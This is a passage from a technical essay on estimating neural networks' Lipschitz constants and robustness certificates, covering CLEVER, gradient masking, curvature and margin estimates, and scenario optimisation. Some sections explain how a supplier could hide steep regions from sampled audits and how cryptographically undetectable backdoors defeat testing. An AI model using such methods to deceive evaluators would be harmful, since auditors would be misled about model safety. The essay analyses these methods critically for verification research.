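different values, where C(U, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of U. Each unit divides the input space with a flat boundary, and the gradient is constant within each of the resulting regions. Three units and two inputs give at most 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions.

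Let p be the share of the ball in which the gradient norm takes its highest value. The largest of n draws equals that value with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which tends to 1 as n grows, and no rescaling gives the maximum a smooth limiting distribution. If p is one thousandth, about 64% of CLEVER's batch maxima equal the highest value exactly. Deeper ReLU networks also have finitely many gradients, so the same argument applies to them.

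A large network has so many regions that the sampled norms look continuous, and a reverse Weibull curve may describe them well. But the curve is then justified only by its fit to the sample, and the theorem no longer gives a reason to expect that fit to continue beyond the data.

### What a good fit shows

Weng and colleagues checked the fit with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest vertical distance between the cumulative distribution of the data and the fitted curve. They counted an image as fitting well if the p-value was above 0.05. Depending on the network and target, 93.3% to 100% of images passed. For four of the eleven networks, every image passed in every setting.

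Passing the test means only that the data do not clearly contradict the curve. The test was also more lenient than it looks, because its standard p-values assume that the curve was fixed before anyone saw the data, whereas here all three parameters were estimated from the same 500 maxima. Fitting the curve to the data shrinks the distance between them, which raises the p-value. The pass rates are evidence of this problem, because a properly calibrated test at the 5% level rejects about one correct fit in twenty, so it should not pass every image even if the reverse Weibull assumption is exactly true.

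More importantly, the test checks the fitted curve only where there are data, and the curve's endpoint lies above all the data. The CIFAR network with one hidden layer passed on 100% of images, yet its average score for runner-up targets was more than twice the size of the attack. The bounded-ReLU network passed on 93.3% of images for least likely targets. The CIFAR result shows that the missing limit for ReLU networks cannot be the whole explanation, because that network used softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU.

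### How far the endpoint is from the data

Even if the maxima follow a reverse Weibull distribution exactly, the endpoint can be very hard to estimate. Suppose the gradient norm is 10 at the centre of a d-dimensional ball and decreases with the square of the distance from the centre, reaching 5 at the surface. The region where the norm exceeds 10 − t is a smaller ball whose radius is proportional to √t, so its volume is proportional to t^(d/2). The limiting distribution of the maxima is therefore reverse Weibull with endpoint 10 and shape c = d/2.

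In two dimensions, the largest of 512,000 sampled norms is typically within about 0.00001 of the endpoint, 10, so the fit can improve the estimate very little. In ten dimensions, the largest norm is about 9.64, so extrapolation could be useful. In the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, it is only about 5.16. The 500 batch maxima would lie roughly between 5.06 and 5.16, and the fit would have to extrapolate from that range to 10.

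A reverse Weibull curve with c = 30 and an endpoint of 5.46 differs from the true curve, with c = 392, by less than one percentage point at every value. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on 500 maxima would almost never tell them apart. Yet for m = 2, the first curve's endpoint gives a radius of 0.37, while the true endpoint gives 0.20. As c grows, the reverse Weibull family approaches the Gumbel family, which has no endpoint, so a small error in the estimated shape moves the endpoint a long way.

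Small shape parameters cause a different problem. If c is below 1, the density of the reverse Weibull distribution rises to infinity at the endpoint. Choosing such a c and moving a down towards the largest observed maximum makes the likelihood arbitrarily high, whatever the data, so the three-parameter likelihood has no maximum. Software returns a local peak or stops at a preset limit. If it keeps increasing the likelihood without a limit, it ends at the largest sampled norm, which is only the lower bound that CLEVER was supposed to improve on. The usual formulas for standard errors also fail when the true c is below 2. Knuth, Chou and colleagues later attached a confidence interval to the fitted endpoint in work on planning with learned models of a system's dynamics, but such an interval still assumes that the maxima follow the fitted family.

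### Steep regions that the samples miss

All of these problems arise even when the samples include some of the tail. The samples may also miss a steep region entirely. If the region fills one ten-millionth of the ball, the probability that all 512,000 points miss it is about 95%. The maxima then have the same distribution as if the region did not exist, and even a perfect fit recovers only the endpoint for the rest of the ball.

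For image classifiers, the neighbourhood of the image is a region of this kind. Almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface, so 512,000 uniform samples from a ball of radius 5 around a CIFAR image will almost certainly include no point closer to the image than 4.95. Carlini and Wagner's attack changed the CIFAR networks' answers with average perturbations between 0.15 and 2.1, so CLEVER estimates the slopes that matter for these perturbations from gradients at points much further away. A smaller R would bring the samples closer, but it would also cap the certified radius, and most samples would still lie near the surface of the smaller ball.

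Extreme value theory extrapolates a trend from moderately large values to slightly larger ones. This is reasonable for a river whose biggest floods have the same causes as its ordinary ones. In a network, however, the steepest gradients may come from a combination of active units that occurs nowhere in the sample, and the theory does not address this possibility.

### CLEVER in later work

Later papers describe CLEVER's output in incompatible ways. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) lists the estimation of Lipschitz constants by extreme value theory under "Approaches with Statistical Guarantees". The survey defines a statistical guarantee as one that includes a quantitative bound on the error of the claim. CLEVER provides no such bound, since it has neither a confidence failure β nor a violation level ε. In the terms used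 earlier, a CLEVER radius is a conditional guarantee, which holds if the fitted endpoint is at least L.

Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, cite CLEVER among methods that seek "tighter upper bounds" for the local constant, but they also correctly describe it as an estimate from random gradients.

Luo and colleagues are more careful in their 2026 review. They say that extreme value methods scale to large networks and often give tight estimates, but add that the methods "do not provide formal certificates". *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) still presents CLEVER as the method for estimating the constant through extreme value theory. Nazarov and colleagues instead present their largest sampled gradient norm as a lower bound on L, without extrapolating.

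## Can an adversary hide the steep places from sampling?

In the examples so far, the samples missed steep regions by accident. An adversary can cause this deliberately, either by searching for inputs that random samples almost never reach or by supplying a network whose steep regions are too small to sample. Adding one layer in front of a network is enough to hide its steepness from CLEVER, the extreme value method of the previous section.

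### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, starts with an ordinary network g that small perturbations can fool and puts a rounding function in front of it. The function replaces each input value x with

h(x) = ceil(255x) / 255,

where ceil rounds up to a whole number. The new network is f(x) = g(h(x)). Ordinary digital pictures store each pixel in 8 bits, so their values already lie on these levels. They pass through the staircase unchanged, and f gives the same answers as g on all of them, including the adversarial ones.

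The gradient of f, however, is zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change in x usually leaves h(x) on the same step. All of CLEVER's 512,000 sampled gradient norms are then zero. With an estimated L of zero, the radius m / L is unbounded, so the score rises to its cap, the sampling radius of 5. For the convolutional MNIST network that Weng and colleagues tested, the average score against any wrong class was 0.72, and successful attacks had an average length of 1.5. Adding a staircase would raise the score to 5 but leave the network about as easy to fool.

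Because f jumps at the edge of every step, it has no Lipschitz constant, and CLEVER's defenders could object that CLEVER is meant only for functions that have one. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep linear ramp. If the ramp fills a fraction p of the step, its slope is 1/p, and h is flat on the rest. The new f is Lipschitz, but as p shrinks, its constant grows without limit while the chance of sampling a nonzero gradient falls towards zero. Unlike the spike argument, which added a steep place in one small ball, this construction surrounds every input with ramps.

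### How narrow the ramps must be

The ramps in Goodfellow's illustration fill a fifth of each step, which is far too wide to escape CLEVER's sampling on an image. In an MNIST sample, about 157 of the 784 pixels would lie on a ramp. The ramps multiply those pixels' gradient entries by 5, which makes the squared gradient norm about 25 / 5 = 5 times that of g. The gradients CLEVER samples would therefore be about 2.2 times as steep as the original network's.

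The steepness stays hidden only if every pixel of every sample misses the ramps. With 512,000 samples of 784 pixels, there are about 4 × 10⁸ coordinate draws. The sampling ball is wide enough to spread each pixel over dozens of steps, so its position within a step is nearly uniform. If ramps occupy a fraction p of each step, the chance that all the draws miss is about exp(−4 × 10⁸ · p). An even chance of hiding the steepness requires p to be about 1.7 × 10⁻⁹, and a 95% chance requires about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the ramp that gives an even chance is only 7 × 10⁻¹² wide. A single hit on it would multiply a gradient entry by about 600 million and push the score close to zero, so CLEVER would report either the maximum radius or almost none.

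In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring representable numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so most ramps this narrow would fall between two of them, and the function would turn back into a staircase with jumps. In 64-bit arithmetic, a ramp in the same range would contain about 60,000 representable numbers and work as designed.

This is not a successful defense of CLEVER, because rounding also undermines the objection to the plain staircase. Rounding means that a network running on a computer is not strictly Lipschitz, so Goodfellow concludes that no network in use meets CLEVER's condition.

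Rounding can also flatten gradients unintentionally. A sigmoid unit outputs s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and its slope is s(1 − s). At z = 20 the slope is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, but 32-bit arithmetic rounds s to exactly 1 and the slope to 0. If enough units saturate, the network looks flat. CLEVER does not detect this, so its users cannot tell a robust network from one whose gradients have vanished. A failed gradient-based attack does not distinguish them either, because gradient masking also makes such attacks fail.

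### The reply from CLEVER's developers

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that an evaluator can work around the masking layer. They borrowed a technique that attackers use against masked defences, called backward pass differentiable approximation. Applied to the staircase, it works as follows:

1. Draw a point x and compute the rounded point h(x).
2. Compute the gradient of g at h(x) by backpropagation, and stop there.
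3. Record its norm as if it were the gradient norm of f at x, on the grounds that h(x) is close to x.

They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network with two masking layers, one that cut each colour channel from 8 bits to 3 and one that applied JPEG compression. Both layers lowered the average score, by 19% to 28% depending on the layer and the target class.

The method prevents the false increase, but it estimates the constant of g, and the certificate has to hold for f. Even if x and y are close, h(x) and h(y) can differ by an extra step in every pixel. For 255 levels and 784 pixels, the extra distance is at most 28/255, or 0.11, so subtracting 0.11 from the radius would repair the certificate, provided the constant of g is right. For 3 bits and the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture, the worst-case extra distance is about 49. The average scores were all below 0.35, so they give no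 guarantee for the network with its rounding layer.

Weng and colleagues also argue that saturation is not a problem because CLEVER uses the raw class scores, before they are converted to probabilities. That avoids saturation in the last layer but not in hidden sigmoid units. They add that CLEVER gives a reasonable score unless backpropagation fails. Backpropagation does occasionally fail for ReLU networks. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* gives the example 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). This function equals x everywhere, but the software library PyTorch computes its slope at zero as 2 instead of 1. The paper proves that almost all ReLU networks are free of this fault, although someone could build one that has it.

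The larger limitation is that the evaluator has to know the masking layer is there. Weng and colleagues accept this and describe CLEVER as a tool for network designers, who know how the network processes its input. Goodfellow had already allowed that a user who knows about the staircase can remove it, so the two papers disagree mainly about who the user is. A supplier may give an outside auditor a network with the staircase placed between two middle layers. The staircase can be built from ordinary ReLU units, since the difference of two such units makes a ramp. An upper bound computed from the weights would be enormous, but that would not look suspicious, because such bounds are often enormous for networks without a staircase too.

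### Searching for steep places

Even if a network wasn't built to hide its steep places, an attacker can choose inputs instead of drawing them at random. A random perturbation of an image is almost perpendicular to the gradient, but an attacker can compute the gradient and follow it. An attacker who finds an unsafe region too small for random inputs to hit can return to it every time. Ordinary changes in the inputs can also take them outside the sampling distribution, but these changes aren't aimed at the steep places.

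An evaluator can search too, by starting at a random point and moving in the direction in which the gradient norm rises fastest. In the earlier example of a 784-dimensional ball, the norm is 10 at the centre and falls to 5 at the surface, and the largest of 512,000 random samples was only about 5.16. From any of those samples, the norm rises fastest towards the centre. If each step halves the distance to the centre, five steps reach a norm of about 9.995.

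In a ReLU network, the gradient norm is constant within each linear region, so it gives the search no direction, but one can maximise the slope between two points instead. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) used gradient ascent to estimate constants in the region within 0.15 of an input, and compared them with an upper bound, the product of the layers' constants. LiResNet, one of the two networks below, is designed to have a small constant.

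| Network | Noise added in training | Found by ascent | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | none | 22 | 37 |
| LiResNet | 0.5 | 4.8 | 6 |
| ResNet-110 | none | 235 | 2.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| ResNet-110 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 1.3 × 10¹¹ |

Ascent that starts from the best random sample and keeps its best result never does worse than sampling alone, but that result, like any sampled slope, is only a lower bound on L. The two columns confine the constant to a fairly narrow range for LiResNet but leave a gap of at least eight orders of magnitude for ResNet-110. Delattre and colleagues say that their local estimates cannot be used directly for certification, and they describe the larger radii derived from those estimates as approximations.

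Ascent also needs a slope that leads to the steep place. On Goodfellow's staircase, the search starts on a flat step and has no slope to follow. The search also cannot detect an isolated spike from outside it.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Cryptography gives a much stronger reason to distrust tests of a network from an unknown supplier. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan classifier. They prove that, if secure digital signatures exist, the company can add a backdoor to any classifier. Anyone who holds a secret key can then slightly change any input and get whatever answer they want. Without the key, no efficient algorithm that can only query the original and backdoored classifiers can find even one input on which they differ, because only a validly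 signed input triggers the backdoor and signatures are hard to forge.

Suppose an efficient estimator that relies only on queries gives the original classifier a radius of 0.5 at some input, and the backdoor needs an input change of only 0.1. On the backdoored version, the estimator almost certainly receives the same answers and again reports 0.5, which is now false. Taking more samples or choosing them adaptively does not help, as long as the total computation is feasible. The spike argument needed a narrower spike for a larger sample, but a single backdoored network defeats every feasible sampling scheme and has an adversarial example near every input.

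CLEVER reads gradients from inside the network, so it is not strictly a query-only method. But sampling gradients is unlikely to help, because if the clean and backdoored networks had different gradients at some point, their outputs would differ nearby, and queries could find that difference. Inspecting the weights might reveal the backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues rule this out for two simpler kinds of model, one built on random Fourier features and the other a ReLU network with one hidden layer. In both cases the supplier tampers only with the random numbers used in training, and the proofs also assume that certain computational problems are hard.

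Undetectable backdoors of this second type make sampled constants wrong, and they make constants proved by sound methods too large to be useful. A sound method never issues a false certificate, so it cannot certify the backdoored network. If it runs efficiently and cannot distinguish that network from the honest one, it must nearly always fail to certify the honest one too.

Randomized smoothing avoids the problem because it changes the classifier as well as testing it, and its proof holds for any underlying network, backdoored or not. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a related defence that adds noise to each input. They warn that it works only if the user knows a limit on the size of the backdoor's perturbations. A supplier who knows how much noise the user will add can design a backdoor that needs larger perturbations.

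### Estimating the constant for each input

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a detector that estimates the constant separately for each input. The detector leaves the classifier unchanged and rejects suspicious inputs.

Suppose an attacker turns a clean input x into an adversarial input z by a change of length at most ε. The original class leads by the margin m(x) before the change and trails by at least m(z) after it. The gap between the two classes therefore moves by at least m(x) + m(z), and it can move by at most √2 · L · ε. Since m(x) is not negative, m(z) is at most √2 · L · ε. A detector that rejects every input with a margin up to that size catches all successful attacks within ε, provided L is a sound bound. On a network designed to have L ≤ 1, this rule caught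 every attack but also rejected 10.5% of clean inputs at ε = 0.1 and 58.5% at ε = 0.5.

For ordinary networks, the detector replaces L with an estimate L′. It runs its own ten-step attack from z to a point z′ within ε of z, and computes L′ from the drop in margin between them. A second version first climbs to a nearby peak of the margin and measures the drop from there. Zhang and colleagues prove that the detector rejects z if L′ is at least L*, the slope needed to explain the change between the clean input and z. For the second version, L* is the slope between the clean input and the peak, and the ten-step attack must also change the answer. The guarantee can hold even if L′ is smaller than the true Lipschitz constant, because L′ only has to be large enough for one pair of points. But L* depends on the clean input, which the detector never sees, so nobody can check the condition when the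 detector is in use.

In experiments the clean input is known, so Zhang and colleagues could count how often the condition held. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks for which the condition held and the detector rejected the attack, over several values of ε. The last column uses the largest L′ from several probes.

| Dataset and version | Ordinary attack | Attack designed for the detector | Same attack, several probes |
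|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, basic | 63–83 | 3–24 | 96.5–99.5 |
| CIFAR-10, with peak | 62–80 | 5–31 | 67.5–99 |
| ImageNet, basic | 20–43 | 3–21 | 89–94 |
| ImageNet, with peak | 64–80 | 12–33 | 93–96 |

The attackers in the last two columns knew about the detector and looked for the wrong answer with the largest possible margin. A larger margin raises L*, which explains why the condition held so much less often. The detector still rejected all of these attacks on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet its basic version missed between 1% and 13% of the attacks that had fooled the classifier. The detector also rejected about 30% of clean inputs on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1 and 93% at ε = 0.5.

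In the basic version with a single probe, the estimated constant cancels. The detector rejects z when m(z) + m(z′) ≤ √2 · L′ · ε, where m(z′) is the margin of z's predicted class at z′. Because z′ is never further than ε from z, the formula for L′ makes the right-hand side equal to m(z) − m(z′). The test then reduces to m(z′) ≤ 0, so the detector rejects an input exactly when its own ten-step attack removes the predicted class's lead.

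The clean original always lies within ε of an adversarial input and has a different answer, so the detector misses the input only if its search finds neither that point nor another like it. An attacker could therefore look for adversarial inputs where the local gradients direct the search away from such points, which would be gradient masking at a single input. Zhang and colleagues' attack made the search harder by enlarging the margin, but they report no attack aimed directly at making the search fail or lowering L′.

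## What goes wrong when remainder terms and margins are estimated?

The certificate m / L is calculated as if the margin shrinks throughout at the steepest slope found anywhere in the region. This is often too pessimistic, because the slope at the input may be much gentler. A more refined certificate starts from the slope at the input, which backpropagation computes directly, and uses a bound on curvature to limit how fast that slope can grow. People often estimate this bound by sampling, as they do L. Some guarantees also rest on an estimated margin, and errors in the two estimates can multiply.

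### The quadratic certificate

Let G be the norm of the score gap's gradient at the input x₀. Suppose that within distance R of x₀, the gradient changes by at most K times the distance moved. K is the same kind of constant as M in the earlier covering bound. For a smooth network, K is the largest norm of the score gap's Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, within distance R of x₀.

1. At distance s from x₀, the slope in any direction is at most G + Ks.
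2. Moving out to distance r lowers the gap by at most the integral of G + Ks from 0 to r, which is Gr + Kr²/2.
3. The gap is therefore at least m − Gr − Kr²/2, and the answer cannot change while this is positive.
4. It reaches zero at r = (√(G² + 2Km) − G) / K.

The term Kr²/2 bounds the remainder, the error from replacing the function with a straight-line approximation. With m = 1 and G = 1, the radius is 0.62 when K = 2 and 0.39 when K = 8.

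Both figures assume that K holds out to the radius computed from it. If K = 2 is known to hold only within 0.5 of the input, the certificate stops at 0.5, because the slope may grow faster beyond that. The certified radius is therefore the smaller of R and the root in step 4. Weng and colleagues prove this for classifiers, and Hait (2026), in *Evidence, Calibration, and Stability*, proves the same bound for how far a statistical test's assumptions can shift before its conclusion reverses. As with L, using a larger ball can reduce the certified radius. If K is 2 within 0.5 and 8 within 1, the small ball certifies a radius of 0.5 and the large one only 0.39.

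Underestimating K enlarges the radius less than underestimating L by the same factor. If the estimate of L is four times too low, the radius m / L is four times too large, but the same error in K at most doubles the radius, and in the example raises it from 0.39 to 0.62. This helps only a little, because a sampled K can be too low by any factor, as the spike argument shows when a smooth bump replaces the cone.

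*Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) shows that the quadratic certificate gives a tighter bound than the plain one only for perturbations up to 2(L − G) / K. With m = 1, G = 1, K = 8 and L = 1.5, that limit is 0.125, and the plain certificate gives a radius of 0.67, while the quadratic one gives 0.39. If both constants are proved, one can compute both radii and keep the larger. If they are estimates, keeping the larger radius tends to select the certificate whose constant was underestimated.

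### A certificate without its linear term

Even with a correct curvature bound, a certificate is not valid if its formula omits the linear term Gr. In *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, Opazo (2026) found this mistake in a certificate that Walter and colleagues had published the same year. That certificate limits how much a classifier's loss, a measure of its prediction error, can rise when the input changes, so m is the tolerated rise in loss. Its derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum of the average loss, where the average gradient is zero, and drops the linear term for every example. But the gradients of individual examples can be nonzero and still cancel in the average.

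Opazo's counterexample has three training examples, all with the input 1. Two are labeled 1 and one is labeled 0, so the best possible classifier gives class 1 a probability of 2/3. Moving the input of a class-1 example from 1 to 0.99 raises its loss by 0.00232, more than 210 times the 0.000011 that the published formula allows. For a tolerance of 0.0001, the formula certifies a radius of 0.0299, although this change of only 0.01 raises the loss by about 23 times the tolerance. Opazo's corrected formula gives a radius of about 0.00043.

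The mistake also matters for trained networks. Opazo perturbed the features entering the last layer of five image classifiers, using 2,048 CIFAR-10 pictures. At a tolerance of 0.10, the radius based on curvature alone allowed too large a rise in loss for 24.43% of the network–picture pairs. The corrected bound held in all 71,680 measurements. Its curvature constant is proved, since it comes from the distances between the last layer's weight vectors. However, the bound covers changes to the features, not to the pixels. Converting it into a radius for pixels requires dividing by a Lipschitz constant for the rest of the network, which brings back the original problem.

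### Second-order CLEVER

Weng and colleagues keep the linear term and estimate K. Their second-order CLEVER draws random points from the ball, computes the Hessian norm at each, and applies the extreme value fit described earlier to the largest norms. They compared it with ordinary CLEVER on a seven-layer CIFAR network with tanh units, using 100 batches of 200 points for each score. The figures below are averages in the Euclidean norm, and the attack is Carlini and Wagner's.

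| Target class | Ordinary CLEVER | Second-order CLEVER | Images on which second-order is larger | Attack size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| least likely | 0.057 | 0.051 | 46% | 0.310 |
| random | 0.049 | 0.036 | 24% | 0.264 |
| runner-up | 0.024 | 0.026 | 82% | 0.101 |

All the average scores are below the attack sizes, as they should be, but this is weak evidence that K was estimated accurately. An image with the average values for random targets has a score of 0.036 and an attack size of 0.264. Its estimated curvature could be another fifty times lower and the score would still be below the attack size, because the score grows at most with the square root of the error in K. The closeness of the two scores, which Weng and colleagues take as a sign that they agree, is also weak evidence, since both methods sample the same kind of ball and can miss the same steep places.

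For a smooth network, K can also be obtained without sampling. Singla and Feizi (2020) derived an efficiently computable upper bound on it in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*.

Estimating K by sampling second derivatives fails for ReLU networks, because those derivatives are zero everywhere except at the kinks, which random points almost never hit. The sampled K is therefore zero, and the certificate becomes m / G, as if the network were linear. For example, the gap g(x) = 1 − x − 9 · max(0, x − 0.1) has a margin of 1 and a slope of magnitude 1 at x = 0, so the certificate with K = 0 gives a radius of 1. But the slope steepens to magnitude 10 at x = 0.1, and the gap reaches zero at x = 0.19.

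One can instead use the plain certificate with L, or replace each ReLU with softplus, a smooth function with a finite K. But softplus has to bend sharply to approximate ReLU closely, and a unit within 0.007 of ReLU has a curvature of about 25 at its bend. The certificate obtained with softplus applies to the smoothed network, and extending it to the original requires a bound on how much the two networks' outputs can differ.

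### Estimated margins

The margin for a single input can be computed directly from the network's scores. But a guarantee that covers many inputs, such as every position a robot might occupy, depends on the smallest margin among them, which is estimated from a sample. The sample may miss the worst input, so the estimate can be too large but never too small. An overestimated margin can make the guarantee false, as can an L underestimated from a sample.

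Suppose the true minimum margin is m = 1 and the true constant is L = 5, so the theorem supports a radius of 0.2. If sampling gives 1.5 for the margin and 3 for the constant, the calculated radius is 0.5. Overestimating the margin by a factor of 1.5 and underestimating the constant by a factor of about 1.67 makes the radius 2.5 times too large.

The two errors are also likely to occur together, because small margins and steep slopes both tend to occur near the borders between classes. A sample that misses part of a border can miss both the smallest margin and the steepest slope.

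If every point in the region lies within h of a sample, the true minimum is at least the sampled minimum minus Lh. In the example, h = 0.1 gives a corrected margin of 1.5 − 5 × 0.1 = 1, and the radius is again 0.2. But an error in L now affects the radius twice, once in the correction and once when dividing the margin by L. With the estimate of 3, the corrected margin is 1.2 and the radius is 0.4, still twice what the theorem supports.

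### Compression with calibrated constants

Engineers compress networks by rounding their weights, removing units or replacing large weight matrices with simpler ones. A guarantee for the compressed network has to bound how far its class scores can move from those of the original network. If every score moves by less than half the margin, the predicted class stays the same.

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *T3C*, offer such a limit for a network that can run at several levels of compression. Changing the weights of one layer by ΔW changes that layer's output by at most the norm of ΔW times the norm of the layer's input, and the later layers then amplify the change. Adding up the layers gives

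change in scores ≤ Σ (sensitivity to the layer's output) × ‖ΔW‖ × ‖layer's input‖.

The proposition covers only the inputs in a calibration set, which has 10,000 training examples in the experiments. A second version replaces the norm of each layer's input with its root mean square over that set. This version bounds the root-mean-square change in the scores, so the change for an individual input may exceed the bound.

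Even for the calibration inputs, the bound depends on the sensitivities. Lamaakal and colleagues estimate these with three to five steps of power iteration, which repeatedly applies a matrix to a trial vector and measures how much the vector stretches. No vector stretches by more than the matrix's norm, so the estimate approaches the true value from below, but the proof assumes that the estimates are not too low.

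The sensitivities also describe the network at its original activations, which compression changes. Lamaakal and colleagues acknowledge that they drop the remainder, which accounts for curvature, but say that this makes the bound "conservative (safe)". In fact, curvature can increase the change in the scores as well as reduce it.

The sum also leaves out the products of errors in different layers. If two layers each multiply their input by 1, and compression changes both factors to 1.1, the output for an input of 1 rises from 1 to 1.21. The formula gives a maximum change of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, but the actual change is 0.21, even though every constant in the formula is exact. The omitted products are small when the weight changes are small, so the result is best read as a first-order approximation for the calibration inputs.

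In the paper's tests, the change in the scores exceeded the reported bound on about 7% to 9% of samples, depending on the model. The bound still correlated with the observed changes across compression levels (0.89 to 0.93), so it can help in choosing between levels. When the inputs come from a new distribution, Lamaakal and colleagues fall back on the largest activation norms seen so far, which may again be below the true maximum.

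A bound of this kind does not need calibration data. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) bounds the effect of pruning, the removal of weights or units, using activation norms proved for every input in the perturbation ball. It also takes the amplification from the pruned network's weights, so the bound covers the whole ball, including untested inputs.

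### A remainder bound from the weights

Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, studies pruning that replaces a hidden unit's output with a constant. To decide which units to remove, the method predicts the resulting rise in loss from first and second derivatives. The remainder is then a third-order term. For each input it is at most ρ|δ|³/6, where δ is the difference between the unit's output and the constant that replaces it, and

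ρ ≤ κ · (product of the later layers' norms)³ · (norm of the unit's outgoing weights)³.

Here κ bounds the third derivative of the loss with respect to the class scores. ρ can be computed without sampled slopes, but it grows quickly with depth because the product of the layer norms is cubed. Four layers with a norm of 2 each contribute a factor of 16³ = 4,096.

The theorem covers the replacement of one unit by a constant and bounds the error in the predicted average loss over the calibration samples. It also requires that no later ReLU unit switches on or off as the replaced unit's output moves to that constant. Asiaee states that such a switch adds an error "not tracked here".

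Pruning usually removes many units at once, and adding up the predictions made for each unit separately ignores how the units interact. Asiaee measured these interactions on random blocks of 32 units in a CIFAR-10 network. The curvature terms that link different units had a combined norm equal to 85% of the norm of the whole curvature matrix, so the bound for one unit is of little use for judging the removal of a block.

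A pruned network can give different answers even when the error in the predicted loss is small. Asiaee separately bounds how often this happens for inputs drawn from a distribution, in tests that also swap some internal activations between inputs. If every margin is at least γ and the mean squared change in the scores is D, the pruned network gives a different answer in at most a fraction 4D/γ² of cases. With D = 0.05 and γ = 2, the bound is 5%. If γ = 2 was estimated from a sample and the true minimum margin is 1, the correct bound is 20%, because the bound is inversely proportional to the square of the margin.

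For any t > 0, the general form of the result bounds the fraction of changed answers by the fraction of cases with a margin of at most 2t, plus D/t², so it doesn't depend on the minimum margin. A few cases with very small margins raise this bound only by the fraction of cases they make up. The fraction of cases with a margin of at most 2t can also be estimated from a sample with a known error, while the minimum margin cannot.

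## What does scenario optimisation guarantee?

Sampling can bound the fraction of cases with small margins, but not the smallest margin. Similarly, although it cannot bound the Lipschitz constant, it can use the largest gradient norm in a sample to bound the fraction of the region where the norm is larger. Scenario optimisation, a method from control engineering, provides a theorem that gives this bound with an explicit sample size. The theorem also covers problems that fit many numbers at once, such as the weights in a network's last layer.

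### Random constraints in place of infinitely many

Many design problems ask for the best values of some decision variables θ, subject to a condition that has to hold for every x in a set:

minimise c · θ subject to f(θ, x) ≤ 0 for all x.

Here x could be an input to a network, a gust of wind or the state of a robot. If the set is infinite, so is the number of constraints, and many such problems are NP-hard even when they are convex, meaning that for each x the permitted values of θ form a region without dents. Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain Convex Programs*, proposed keeping only a random selection of the constraints:

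1. Draw N values of x independently from some distribution.
2. Solve the problem with the corresponding N constraints and ignore the others.
3. Bound the probability V that the solution breaks the constraint for a fresh x from the same distribution.

Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, illustrate this with 1,650 random points in the plane. They fit the strip with the smallest vertical width that contains all the points. The strip has three decision variables (slope, height and width), and V is the share of the distribution that lies outside it. Three points touch its edges, and removing any one of the other 1,647 would not change the strip. A support constraint is one whose removal would change the solution, and a convex problem with d variables has at most d of them.

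This fact gives a crude bound. If three particular points determine a strip that misses more than a fraction ε of the distribution, the chance that the other N − 3 points all land inside it is below (1 − ε)^(N−3). There are C(N, 3) ways to choose the three points, so the probability of ending up with such a strip is at most C(N, 3) · (1 − ε)^(N−3). For N = 1,650 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 48.4, which is useless because a probability is never more than 1.

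Campi and Garatti removed the overcounting and proved that, for every convex problem with d decision variables,

P(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i from 0 to d − 1.

The right-hand side is the chance of getting fewer than d heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. For the strip it is about 10⁻⁵, so with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁵ the strip contains at least 99% of the distribution, whatever that distribution is. The bound is exact for problems that, like this one, practically always have d support constraints, so no smaller bound can hold for all convex problems.

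### The number of samples

To use the theorem, one picks a violation level ε and a confidence failure β, and looks for an N that brings the right-hand side down to β. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, give a simple sufficient size:

N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + d).

For ε = 0.01, β = 10⁻⁶ and d = 10, this is 200 · (13.82 + 10), so 4,764 samples are enough. Solving the binomial formula numerically gives 3,260.

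High confidence requires relatively few extra samples because β appears only inside a logarithm. Lowering β from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻²⁰ raises the sample size from 4,764 to 11,211. With β kept at 10⁻⁶, lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises it to 476,311. A scenario guarantee can therefore be practically certain to be true, but it will usually still allow a noticeable fraction of failures.

The dimension of x does not appear in the formula, so the sample size is the same for two pixels as for two million. But the sample size grows linearly with the number of decision variables, and *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (2023) notes that this growth cannot be improved for convex problems in general. Fitting a million weights at ε = 0.01 would take about 200 million samples, even if the problem were convex.

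### The sampled maximum as a quantile

The Lipschitz constant of a differentiable gap g in a ball solves a problem of this kind with one variable: minimise L subject to ‖∇g(x)‖ ≤ L for all x in the ball. The scenario version returns the largest gradient norm in the sample. With d = 1 the binomial sum reduces to (1 − ε)^N, which is the probability that all N draws, and therefore the largest, miss the top fraction ε of the distribution of gradient norms.

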